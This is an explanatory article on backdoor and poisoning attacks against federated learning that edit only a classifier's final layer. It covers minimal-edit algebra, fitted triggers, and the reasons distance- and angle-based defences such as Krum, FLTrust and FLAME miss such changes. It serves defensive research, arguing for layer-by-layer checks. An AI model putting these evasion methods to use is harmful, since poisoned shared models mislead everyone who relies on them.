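# Final-layer attacks on federated learning and the case for layer-by-layer checks

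## How does federated learning work, and how are client updates checked?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server coordinates the training and receives only the changes that each client's training makes to the model, never the raw data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private to collect. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe its use in Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's QuickType. They distinguish cross-device learning, which involves up to ten billion phones or sensors, from cross-silo learning, which typically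 involves 2 to 100 organisations.

Because the training data stays private, the server has to judge each client by the update it returns. A malicious client can exploit this by tampering with only the last layer of the model. In a classifier, that layer produces every score but holds a tiny share of the parameters, so checks that treat the whole update as one long vector can miss a change confined to it.

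### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. The server picks some of the available clients and sends each of them the current global model, which is a long list of parameters, w. Each client trains this model on its own data for a few passes, using stochastic gradient descent (many small steps, each of which lowers the error on a batch of examples), and ends up with a local model wₖ. The difference gₖ = wₖ − w is the client update. It has exactly as many entries as the model has parameters. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the global model:

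w_new = w + Σ (nₖ / n) gₖ

Here nₖ is the number of training examples at client k, and n is the total across the clients in the round. The next round starts from w_new. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) instead gives every client equal weight, because a malicious client can lie about the size of its dataset.

Federated averaging combines separately trained networks by averaging their parameters, and it depends on the networks starting from the same parameters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random parameters, the result was bad. When both had started from the same parameters, the averaged network had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. The defences also depend on this shared start, because it lets them compare updates entry by entry.

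Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical phone deployment uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Security experiments are usually much smaller. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and selected ten per round.

### The classifier and its final layer

Most of the models in this literature are classifiers, and a classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer but the last, turns an input into a vector h, the embedding (also "penultimate-layer representation"). The final layer, or output layer, or classifier head, turns the embedding into one score per class:

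z = Wh + b

The matrix W has one row for each class, and the bias vector b has one number for each class. The score for a class, called its logit, is the dot product of its row with h, plus its bias. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the model's answer is the class with the largest logit.

In one of the digit recognisers that McMahan and colleagues trained, two convolutional layers feed a layer of 512 units, whose output is h, and the final layer maps those 512 numbers to ten digits. W therefore has 5,120 entries and b has ten. Together they make up 5,130 of the model's 1,663,370 parameters, or about 0.3 percent, but the model uses them to classify every input.

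### What a malicious client controls

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) sets out a threat model that later work largely shares. The attacker has complete control over the data, training procedure and submitted weights of one or more clients, and can change all three from round to round. The attacker does not control the server or the honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues and Zhuang and colleagues also assume that malicious clients make up less than half of all clients.

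Attackers attempt either untargeted poisoning or a backdoor. Untargeted poisoning aims to make the global model worse overall or stop it from converging. A backdoor leaves the model accurate on ordinary inputs but makes it give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a small pattern of pixels or a naturally occurring feature. In one example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels cars with a racing stripe as birds. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a server can catch untargeted poisoning fairly easily by testing each update for accuracy. The same test is of little use against a backdoor, because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger.

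Attacks also differ in method. In data poisoning, the client trains as instructed but on tampered examples. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, gave each of ten honest clients the images of a single digit, then added clients that held 1s labeled as 7s. One such client caused the final model to classify 35.9 percent of 1s as 7s. Two raised this to 96.2 percent because they outnumbered the only honest client that held 1s.

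In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the training process or edits the weights directly, for instance by enlarging the update so that it survives the averaging. This is far more efficient. In the 2018 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight malicious clients were enough for 50 percent accuracy on the backdoor, where data poisoning needed 400. (Later work tempers this somewhat. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, judge that the method carries over poorly to new settings because it has so many parameters to tune.)

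The server receives a vector either way, so it cannot see whether the client trained on poisoned data or edited the update directly. The distinction matters for attacks on single layers, because ordinary training on poisoned data changes every layer of the network at least a little. In a final-layer-only attack, the client sends an update that differs from an honest one only in the final layer. To do this, it has to edit that layer itself or hold the others at their honest values. In a partial-layer attack, the client does the same with a small set of layers, which may or may not include the final one.

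### How the server checks updates

Plain averaging offers no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can force the average to equal any vector U it likes. With n clients of equal weight it sends n times U, minus the sum of everyone else's updates, and the honest contributions cancel. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for participants that may behave arbitrarily.)

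Krum, the remedy in the same paper, selects one update and discards the rest. It is designed for n updates, of which at most f are malicious. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest sum. Krum ignores the more distant updates because colluding clients could exploit a simpler sum over all the others. Some would send vectors remote enough to drag the overall mean away from the honest updates, and another would send that displaced mean, which the server would select.

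MultiKrum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the m updates with the lowest ones, so it discards fewer honest updates. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this version is provably robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, showing that the squared distance between MultiKrum's output and the honest mean is at most a certain multiple of the variance among the honest updates. For 100 clients, ten of them malicious, their formulas cap that multiple at about 2.6 for MultiKrum with m = 90 and about 6.6 for Krum.

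*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server its own update to compare with the clients' updates. The server collects a small clean dataset of about 100 examples and trains on it each round as a client would. Each client then gets a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales all client updates to the length of its own update and averages them, weighted by trust score.

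In FoolsGold, a defence proposed by Fung and colleagues, the server measures the cosine similarity between clients' accumulated updates and reduces the weight of those that are too alike. This works because clients controlled by one attacker push the model towards the same goal, while honest clients with different data do not. A lone attacker tends to escape because no other client sends similar updates. Accumulating updates also requires the same clients to return, but Avent and colleagues expect a typical phone to take part in a task only once. For deep networks, Fung and colleagues compared only the output-layer gradients, so FoolsGold is not strictly a whole-update check, though Zhuang and colleagues group it with FLTrust as a distance-based defence.

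FLAME first flattens each client's model into one vector of weights, clusters these vectors by the angles between them, and drops the outliers. It then shortens updates that exceed the median length and, after averaging, adds random noise to remove whatever remains of a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues do not expect the clustering to catch every malicious model, because an attacker can keep both the angle and the length close to those of honest models. Clustering is meant to remove the most damaging models, which reduces the noise needed.

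The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean work parameter by parameter and compute no score for the update as a whole. For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' values. The median rule takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyzes both statistically and shows that the trimmed mean reaches the best possible order of error, while the median needs weaker assumptions but has an extra error term.

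All of these rules need access to individual updates, which the server doesn't have in some deployments. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so that nobody can reconstruct a client's data from its update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that it makes their attack easier, because the server can no longer spot an anomalous update or trace it to a sender. Fung and colleagues assume that the server does not use it. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that runs under encryption, which suggests that privacy and update checks are compatible in principle, though combining them takes extra engineering and computation.

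### Why honest clients can look unusual

Detecting outliers requires some idea of what an honest update looks like. This is easy if the data are IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each client's examples amount to a random draw from one common pool. Federated data are rarely IID because people photograph different things and write in different ways, and McMahan and colleagues treat non-IID data as a defining feature of federated learning. A client whose photos are nearly all of cats will send an update that raises the score for cats and lowers the others. This honest update may still be further from the average than one from an attacker who deliberately stays close to it.

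Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum is robust, assuming that honest updates are independent draws from a single distribution. The 2026 bound for MultiKrum does not require that assumption, but it is a multiple of the variance among honest updates, so it permits more error as those updates become more varied.

Fung and colleagues found in 2018 that MultiKrum rejected the honest clients when honest updates varied widely and malicious ones were close together. In 2023 experiments by Zhuang and colleagues, how much accuracy MultiKrum lost depended heavily on the network. These experiments used an ordinary backdoor attack on non-IID data from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Switching from plain averaging to MultiKrum cut the VGG19 network's accuracy on normal images from 79 to 59 percent, while the ResNet18 network lost only about three points.

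FoolsGold, by contrast, treats diversity as a sign of honesty, so it can penalise honest clients that resemble others. This happened in one test on network-traffic data, where an honest client resembled the attacker.

Client data can also be more or less non-IID, and researchers simulate this in different ways. Zhang and colleagues draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α = 0.5, where a smaller α produces more lopsided mixes. Zhuang and colleagues use another scheme with a different parameter. Two results "on non-IID data" may therefore involve quite different amounts of disagreement among honest clients.

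### Three measures

Besides accuracy on normal inputs, evaluations of backdoor defences often report three metrics, all defined by Zhuang and colleagues. The backdoor success rate, which Zhang and colleagues call the "attack success rate", is the share of triggered inputs that the global model assigns to the attacker's class. With ten classes, Zhuang and colleagues count a rate below 10 percent as a failed attack. The malicious acceptance rate is the share of malicious updates that a defence lets into the aggregate, and the benign acceptance rate is the share of honest updates that it lets in.

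In their test of an ordinary backdoor attack on VGG19, again with non-IID data, the backdoor success rate averaged 75 percent under plain averaging. With MultiKrum, which accepted 10 percent of the malicious updates, it fell to 8 percent. MultiKrum also accepted only 43 percent of the honest updates, because it keeps a fixed number of updates whatever they look like. Several of the acceptance rates for honest updates in these experiments are exactly 44.44 percent, which is what a server would get if nine of ten updates were honest and it kept four of those nine. Because the number kept is fixed, each malicious update that gets in pushes an honest one out. FLAME has no such quota, and on the same task it accepted 74 percent of honest updates and 17 percent of malicious ones.

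So a benign acceptance rate means little without the malicious acceptance rate and the number of updates the rule keeps. Acceptance also doesn't always lead to harm, since a malicious update can pass the filter and still fail to install its backdoor. The median and the trimmed mean don't accept or reject clients, so they have no acceptance rates, and comparisons involving them have to use the backdoor success rate and ordinary accuracy.

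## What can an attacker do by changing only the final layer?

The earlier layers map an input to an embedding h, and the final layer uses h to assign the input to a class. An attacker who edits only the final layer's weights W and biases b can move the boundaries between classes but cannot change the embeddings. The class scores z = Wh + b are linear in W and b, so simple algebra gives the exact effect of any such edit.

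### Changing a bias or a row

Adding a number c to the bias of one class raises that class's score by c on every input. Suppose a photo of a dog scores 9 for "dog" and 5 for "cat". Raising the cat bias by slightly more than 4 makes the model label this photo "cat", along with every other photo on which "cat" trailed the leading class by 4 or less. The shift is the same with or without a trigger, so a bias change alone makes a poor backdoor. It lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and a server can measure that loss.

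Changing a row of W is more selective. If the attacker adds a vector v to the target class's row, the target's score rises by the dot product v·h, which depends on how far the input's embedding h points in the direction of v. Inputs whose embeddings are at right angles to v keep their old scores. A backdoor needs this selectivity, and the difficulty of creating one depends on how large v has to be.

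### The smallest change that flips an answer

Take one embedding h, with true class y and target class t. The attacker wants to raise the target's score relative to the true class's score by a margin g. If the two rows change by Δw_t and Δw_y, the difference between the scores changes by

(Δw_t − Δw_y)·h = g

Any part of the change at right angles to h is wasted, so the cheapest edit adds a multiple of h to the target's row and subtracts a multiple of h from the true class's row. The total size is smallest when each row does half the work:

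Δw_t = g h / (2||h||²) and Δw_y = −g h / (2||h||²)

Each row then changes by a vector of length g / (2||h||). The Frobenius norm of the whole change, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √2 times that:

||ΔW|| = g / (√2 ||h||)

For g = 4 and ||h|| = 10, this comes to about 0.28. A margin of exactly 4 only produces a tie in the dog example, so the attacker needs slightly more. Editing only the target's row would take 0.4. Changing the biases as well reduces the required change by less than one percent.

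Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, solve the same problem for any single layer of a network, provided that the layers after it can be inverted locally. They also prove a looser bound that holds for all architectures and for changes to several layers at once. If the true class leads by a margin γ, a change Δθ to the parameters can flip the answer only if

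γ ≤ √2 L ||Δθ||

where L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the scores can move as the parameters move. For the final layer L is simply ||h||, and the bound turns into the formula above. The edit to the two rows is therefore the best an attacker can do in that layer.

To test the exact result, Evans and Tanner trained a small five-layer network to sort points in a plane into four classes. They calculated the minimum change for each layer, then trained that layer alone to make the network misclassify one point, with a penalty on the size of the change. Seven of the fifteen runs succeeded, and all seven used a change larger than the calculated minimum. The minimum was 0.421 for the first layer, 0.104 for the fourth and 0.105 for the last, so in this network an attack on the final layer could be much smaller than one on the first, but no smaller than one on the fourth. Evans and Tanner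 also prove that letting the attacker change more layers never raises the minimum, since the attacker can leave the extra layers alone. Confining an attack to the final layer therefore changes fewer parameters but may require a larger total change.

An edit to the final layer that flips one input also affects other inputs, so it is not yet a backdoor. For another embedding h′, the margin between the two classes shifts by g(h·h′)/||h||². If h′ has the same length as h and is at an angle of 60 degrees to it, the shift is half of g. Many networks end their feature extractor with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The dot product of two such embeddings is never negative, so an edit that pushes one input towards the target class never pushes another input away from it.

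To avoid affecting clean inputs, the attacker has to build the change from something that only triggered inputs have. Write the triggered embedding as h + d, where d is the shift that the trigger causes. If d is at right angles to the clean embeddings, an edit built from d instead of h leaves every clean score unchanged, and its norm is g / (√2 ||d||). A shorter shift therefore requires a larger edit, and the shift is usually much shorter than the embedding. With ||d|| = 1, a margin of 4 requires an edit of norm 2.8 instead of 0.28, or about 3.8 if the target has to gain that margin over all nine other classes of a ten-class model.

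### What the unchanged layers must supply

If d is zero, no edit works, because two inputs with the same embedding get the same scores whatever W and b contain. The theorem of Evans and Tanner extends this to several inputs. If one embedding is a weighted sum of others, its scores must change by the same weighted sum of their changes. So if an attacker allows no change on the clean inputs, the scores can't change on a triggered input whose embedding is a weighted sum of theirs. With embeddings of 512 numbers, 512 clean examples with linearly independent embeddings span the whole space, so every triggered embedding is such a sum. In practice, the attacker has to accept small shifts on clean inputs and look for directions in which clean embeddings have only small components.

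Such directions can be very effective for planting a backdoor in a linear classifier, which is what the final layer is once the embeddings are fixed. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned training example can install a backdoor with high probability. If the clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the poisoned direction, the poisoned classifier gives the same outputs as the clean one on all clean inputs. The attacker doesn't need to know the data, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to most of the data. But in the linear case the attacker adds the trigger directly to the classifier's input. A client with a fixed feature extractor can add a trigger only to the image, and there may be no image that the extractor maps into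 the unused direction.

One way round this is to choose the weight first and then fit the trigger to it. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) does this in an attack on deployed models, outside federated learning. The attacker picks one weight in the final layer, which connects one entry of the embedding to the target class, and raises it above 1 by flipping a single bit in the computer's memory. Most weights lie between −1 and 1. The attacker then optimises a trigger that makes the embedding entry large. In the paper's illustration, the weight goes from 0.75 to 1.5 and the entry from 0.1 to 10, so together they add 15 to the target's score. Across four image datasets, the attack sent an average of 99.6 percent of triggered images to the target class and reduced accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. A trigger chosen in advance would not be enough, because it might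 not raise the right entry.

In *TBT* (2019), flipping 84 of 88 million bits was enough to send 92 percent of CIFAR-10 test images to a target class when the images carried a fitted trigger. *Deep TROJ* (2024) describes earlier attacks of this type as aimed mainly at the last classification layer. A malicious federated client also holds a full copy of the model and could fit a trigger in the same way, but it can't write to the shared model directly, so its change has to survive the averaging.

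An attacker can also activate a backdoor by changing only the final layer if the extractor has already learned the trigger. Evans and Tanner poisoned the training of image classifiers with pictures that had a white square in the corner, so that the square triggered the backdoor only after the model was compressed. For the CIFAR-10 models, the compression replaced the final layer's matrix with a rank-8 approximation and changed nothing else. In a VGG16 network, this raised the backdoor success rate from 10.1 to 96.2 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.9 to 85.1 percent.

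An attacker can also skip the artificial trigger and exploit a direction that the extractor relies on in normal use. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes an edit to the last linear layer of a network that produces face embeddings. This layer is the end of the extractor, not a classifier head. Multiplying its matrix by a projection erases one direction from all embeddings. If that direction is the difference between two people's average embeddings, the system loses much of the information that distinguished them. The calculation needs no training, and the same algebra would apply to W.

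### Averaging and honest retraining

These margins are for the attacker's own copy of the model. The server averages the clients' updates, which shrinks the attacker's change to W, and the margin shrinks by the same factor because the scores are linear in W. With ten equally weighted clients, one of them malicious, an edit that produces a margin of 4 in the attacker's copy produces a margin of 0.4 in the global model. In the simulations by Zhuang and colleagues, one client in ten was also malicious on average.

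Averaging weakens open sabotage in the same way. A client could swap the rows and biases for "cat" and "dog", so that its own model labels every cat it previously recognised as a dog. If the nine other clients leave the layer unchanged, averaging reduces the gap between the two scores to 80 percent of its old size without changing its sign, so the averaged model labels none of those cats as dogs.

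To compensate, the attacker can multiply the change by ten, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did with entire updates. This raises the norm from 0.28 to 2.8, which makes the change easier to detect. Or the attacker can send the small change every round, but honest clients keep retraining the layer and wear down the accumulated margin. If their training removes a fifth of that margin each round and the attacker adds 0.4, the margin levels off at 2 and never reaches 4. If honest training removes only 5 percent, the margin passes 4 after 14 rounds.

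How much of an attacker's change honest training removes depends on the direction of the change. Honest clients quickly repair an inflated bias, because every example pushes it back. For an example with embedding h, a step of gradient descent changes W by a multiple of (q − p)hᵀ, where p holds the predicted probabilities and q has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Honest clients compute these steps from clean embeddings, so they never correct a change to W along a direction in which those embeddings have no component. A backdoor therefore lasts longest in the directions that least harm clean accuracy.

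Weight decay and retraining of the extractor can still weaken the backdoor. Weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks all weights a little at every step, including those that don't affect predictions on the training data. In ordinary federated learning, the honest clients also retrain the extractor, which gradually changes the features it produces for triggered inputs until the edited row no longer matches them.

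### When clients train only the classification layers

In federated transfer learning, the server trains the feature extractor on public data and freezes it, and the clients then train only the classification layers on their private data. Hospitals might do this to adapt a general image model to their patients. Every malicious update is confined to the classification layers, even when the client simply trains on poisoned examples.

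*Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes a particularly clear example of such an attack, in which ten clients upload only a linear head. In some training images, the malicious clients turn a fixed pattern of 32 pixels in the corner white and change the label to "donut". The backdoor can work only if those pixels move the embedding in a direction that a linear head can associate with donuts.

Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026) study this setting in the most detail in *Let's focus*, using an attack they first described for image classifiers in a 2024 version of the paper. They doubted that ordinary poisoning would work. In standard federated learning, a backdoor trains the extractor to detect a new pattern, such as a small square. A frozen extractor is unlikely to respond to a square that was irrelevant to its original training. The classification layers then receive the original object's features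 with the wrong label, so they mostly learn to confuse the two classes.

They made the trigger from features that the extractor had already learned. They used an explainability tool to find the part of each image that the model relied on most, and covered it with a pattern optimised so that the frozen extractor would produce features resembling those of the target class. In the main experiments, one of the ten clients was malicious and poisoned about one percent of its data, and the server used FoolsGold. The table compares the results with those of four conventional triggers and of A3FL, an earlier attack that optimises its trigger but not the trigger's position. All figures are percentages.

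| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, fitted trigger | Backdoor success, fitted trigger | Backdoor success, best conventional trigger | Backdoor success, A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 81.8 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 2.6 | 31.2 |
| CINIC-10 (same classes, more images) | 71.0 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 4.8 | 24.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.0 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 1.4 | 10.0 |
| GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | 95.0 | 94.7 | 68.5 | 4.7 | 10.1 |

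The conventional triggers failed as predicted, and they lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four to six percentage points. The trigger's position mattered a great deal. When Arazzi and colleagues put an optimised pattern in a fixed corner, the attack success rate was only 32.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 percent on SVHN.

The attack also worked on text and medical images. It succeeded on 93.4 percent of triggered inputs in CARER, a collection of short texts labelled by emotion, and 71.4 percent in IMDB film reviews. Its success rate was 83.7 percent on bowel-tissue slides, 96.7 percent on retinal scans and 77.1 percent on kidney cells. With less visible versions of the trigger, the rates on these medical images fell to 65.0, 93.3 and 65.2 percent.

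These numbers show that a frozen extractor does not protect against an attacker who fits the trigger to it, but they are weaker evidence of how much the poisoned classification layers contribute. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that if an input's internal representation exactly matches the target's, the model must give the target's label whatever the later weights are. A trigger that hides the original object under features of the target class comes close to such a match, so it might fool even an unpoisoned model. The main comparison gives no success rate for that case.

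Several results fit this suspicion. With a single attacker, going from ten clients to 100 should dilute the poisoned update about tenfold under plain averaging, but the attack's success rate fell by at most five points. On three of the four datasets in the table, it hardly changed as the malicious share rose from 10 to 50 percent. It was also similar in a separate test with 30 percent poisoned data, at 91.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and 72.1 percent on SVHN. After the attackers had left and honest clients had trained for ten more epochs, success was only about 5 percent lower. That persistence is consistent with a backdoor in an unused direction, but also with a trigger that never needed the poisoning.

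Traffic signs are the exception. Success there rose to 86.5 percent with the heavier poisoning and approached 100 percent when half the clients were malicious, so changing the classification layers probably did matter. Success also rose on all four datasets as the clients' data became more uneven, though the results varied widely between runs. Arazzi and colleagues attribute this rise to honest clients holding fewer examples of the target class, which gives the attacker more influence over it.

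FoolsGold penalises similarity, so the honest clients, which resembled one another, lost weight while the attackers kept the maximum. This undid much of the dilution and made the attack stronger than it was without a defence. Krum, the trimmed mean, FLAME and CrowdGuard (which inspects hidden layers) left the success rate mostly unchanged except on traffic signs, where they reduced it but could still leave it above 50 percent. Adding noise to the labels the server uses to train the extractor helped more in some cases. On SVHN, one step up in noise cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 32 percent and accuracy from 93.9 to 93 percent.

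The set-up limits what these results show about a single linear layer. The classification part had two to four layers, so it could learn more complicated rules than W and b allow. Conventional triggers failed despite this advantage, which is stronger evidence that they would fail on a single layer, but the fitted triggers may have succeeded partly because of it. The public data also came from the same dataset as the private data, which gave the attacker an unusually good sample of the target class.

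The defences had an advantage here over ordinary federated learning because the clients sent only classification layers, so a malicious change could not be hidden among millions of honest extractor parameters. Most of the defences still missed it. Arazzi and colleagues attribute this to the trigger, which consists of ordinary features of the target class, so training on it produces an update only slightly different from an honest one.

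## Why can a check on the whole update miss a change in the final layer?

When clients send the whole model, a whole-update check combines all its parameters into one distance, angle or norm, and a change confined to the final layer accounts for only a small part of the result. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) make this point about backdoors in a few layers, arguing that treating all layers alike dilutes the signal across millions of clean parameters. Two calculations illustrate how strong the dilution can be, though both rest on simplified assumptions and neither describes a measured attack.

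### Illustration: the angle

Split an honest update u into u₁, the part for the earlier layers, and u₂, the part for the final layer. Let s be the final layer's share of the squared length, so that ||u₂||² = s||u||². A malicious client now reverses the sign of u₂ and leaves u₁ alone. The new update u′ = (u₁, −u₂) has the same length as u, and the dot product of the two is ||u₁||² − ||u₂||². Dividing by ||u||² gives

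cos(u, u′) = 1 − 2s

For s = 0.05, the cosine is 0.90, which is an angle of about 26 degrees. The final layer's own cosine is −1 because that layer now points in the opposite direction.

The server never has the original u, so it compares the update with other clients' updates or, in FLTrust, with one it computed itself. Suppose an honest update has a cosine of 0.5 with the server's, both in the final layer and in the rest, and the final layer holds the same share s of the squared length in both updates. Reversing the final layer then lowers the cosine to 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The malicious client's trust score therefore falls by only a tenth. It would drop to zero only if the final layer held at least half of the squared length.

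Distances change even less. Two updates of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are 1 apart, and reversing the final layer of one of them increases the distance to 1.05. Honest clients with different data could easily differ by that much.

### Illustration: the distance

Now suppose that every honest update equals a common mean plus independent, normally distributed noise, with the same standard deviation σ in each of the d parameters. The squared distance of an honest update from the mean is then dσ² on average, and it varies between clients with a standard deviation of √(2d) σ². A malicious client adds a shift of length D, confined to m parameters, to an otherwise honest update. This raises the expected squared distance by D², whether the server measures it over all d parameters or only over those m. But the noise is smaller in the restricted test, where the standard deviation is √(2m) σ². The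 shift therefore stands out more there by a factor of

√(d/m)

The ten-class version of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11.17 million parameters, of which 5,130 are in the final layer. If all parameters change by similar amounts, the Euclidean norm of the whole update is about 47 times that of the final layer's update.

If the client moves each final-layer parameter by just under a third of σ, the excess is five standard deviations in a test on that layer but only about a tenth of one in a test on the whole update, which is too small to detect. The excess grows with the square of the shift, so the factor of 47 overstates how much further the attacker can move the parameters. To reach five standard deviations in the whole-update test, the client would have to move each final-layer parameter by about 2.1σ, which is seven times as far.

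Most of this advantage comes from knowing which parameters to check. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) studied the related problem of detecting that some of p regression coefficients are not zero, when only about p^(1−α) of them are and nobody knows which. They showed that a test which pools all the coefficients is essentially optimal for α up to 1/2, under some conditions, but not beyond. The final layer of ResNet-18 corresponds to an α of about 0.47, so if a client changes the whole layer, a server that doesn't know where the change is may not be able to do much better than a pooled test. An edit to only two rows of W, as in the smallest change that flips an answer, corresponds to about 0.57, where better tests exist even without that knowledge. The comparison is loose, since their results describe the limit as p grows, but it explains why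 grouping parameters by layer helps: the server can use the network's structure to identify parameters that are likely to change together.

### Real final layers are noisier

Assuming equal noise is unrealistic and exaggerates the dilution. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, note that the final layer of their network, ResNet-20, has larger weights than the other layers and proportionally higher variance. A change there adds more to the Euclidean distance than you would expect from the layer's parameter count.

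If the noise in the final layer has a standard deviation r times as large as elsewhere, the distance calculation gives an advantage of √(1 + (d − m)/(r⁴m)) for testing that layer alone. For ResNet-18, again as an illustration, this gives the following values.

| Noise in the final layer, relative to other layers | Advantage of testing the final layer alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 5.3 |
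| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 |

The advantage shrinks quickly because a noisy final layer accounts for most of the variation in the total distance, so the whole-update check becomes largely a check on that layer. The two illustrations therefore don't both fully apply to the same network. For the final layer of ResNet-18 to make up 5 percent of the squared length, its parameters would have to move about eleven times as much as the others. If honest clients' updates also differed in that proportion, testing the layer's distance separately would gain almost nothing.

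Honest clients' models differ most in the last layers, at least when their data are non-IID. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) measured how far federated training moves each layer from the weights that central training would produce. The gap grew in every layer as the clients' class mixes became more uneven, and it grew most in the first convolutional layer and the last fully connected one. *No Fear of Heterogeneity* (2021) compared the features that different clients' models compute and found them least similar in the classifier. *PLayer-FL* (2025) also found that later layers diverge markedly across clients, but unlike the 2018 paper, it found that early layers reach similar solutions even with non-IID data.

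The disagreement in the final layer also depends on which classes each client has in its data. *FedClust* (2024) describes an experiment in which ten clients trained a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, one group on five of the classes and the other on the remaining five. The distances between their final-layer weights reflected this split. A client with only cat photos and one with only dog photos push the cat and dog rows in opposite directions, so a negative cosine between two clients' final-layer updates doesn't prove an attack.

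The pattern also means that the noise in different weights isn't independent. When a client has no dogs in its data, all the weights in the dog row tend to shift together, so the layer behaves as though it had far fewer than 5,130 independent parameters. Its distance from the mean then varies more between honest clients than the calculation assumes, and a server that tests the layer alone has to allow larger deviations or reject more honest clients.

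### The high-dimensional attack on Krum

The weakness of whole-vector distances was known before anyone applied it to single layers. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) pointed out that small disagreements across many parameters can add up to the same distance as one large disagreement on a single parameter, so the distance can't distinguish the two. The attacker in the paper knows all the honest updates, sends their average on every parameter but one, and sets the remaining parameter to a large value.

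Under the noise model above, an honest ResNet-18 update lies about √d σ, or 3,300σ, from the mean. An attacker that copies the average everywhere else can therefore move one parameter by nearly 3,300σ and still be no further away than an honest client. If it spreads the change evenly over the final layer, it can move each parameter there by 47σ. The figure in the distance illustration was only 2.1σ because the malicious client kept ordinary noise in all the other layers. The attacker's other layers would match the average suspiciously well, but a single distance for the whole update doesn't show this.

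El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that the rules of the time, including Krum, leave the attacker a margin that grows at least as fast as √d. Convergence proofs don't rule this out, since training can converge to a useless model. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves a related result for a stronger attacker, who can corrupt different clients' values on different parameters. No rule that outputs one of the submitted vectors, as Krum does, can withstand such an attacker, because every vector may contain a corrupted entry. The theorem doesn't directly cover an attack on only the final layer, because the honest clients' vectors remain clean. But Krum still selects a whole update, so if it selects the malicious one, it takes the altered layer along with the rest.

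El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a remedy, Bulyan, which adds a second step that works parameter by parameter. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates. It then takes each parameter's values from the selected updates and averages only those closest to their median. This reduces the attacker's margin to the order of 1/√d, but Bulyan requires that fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious.

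### Rules that work parameter by parameter

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean avoid the dilution because they treat each final-layer weight independently of the other 11 million parameters. The server would discard a value of 47σ as an obvious outlier.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) exploits a different weakness in these rules. The attacker changes many parameters slightly, keeping each value within the range that honest clients produce. Some honest values lie further from the mean than these, so the malicious values look central. The attacker can estimate the range from the data of the clients it controls, without seeing anyone else's updates.

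In 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, all clients had IID data and a fifth were malicious. The model's accuracy was 59.6 percent without an attack. Shifting every parameter by one standard deviation cut that accuracy by about two thirds under Krum, 52 percent under Bulyan and 45 percent under the trimmed mean. Under plain averaging it fell by only 28 percent, because the honest majority's values diluted the malicious ones.

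The same approach also planted backdoors. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, the backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10 was 81 percent under the trimmed mean, 84 percent under Bulyan and 95 percent under Krum, but only 7 percent under plain averaging. Accuracy on normal images fell by 4 to 8 percentage points under the three defences.

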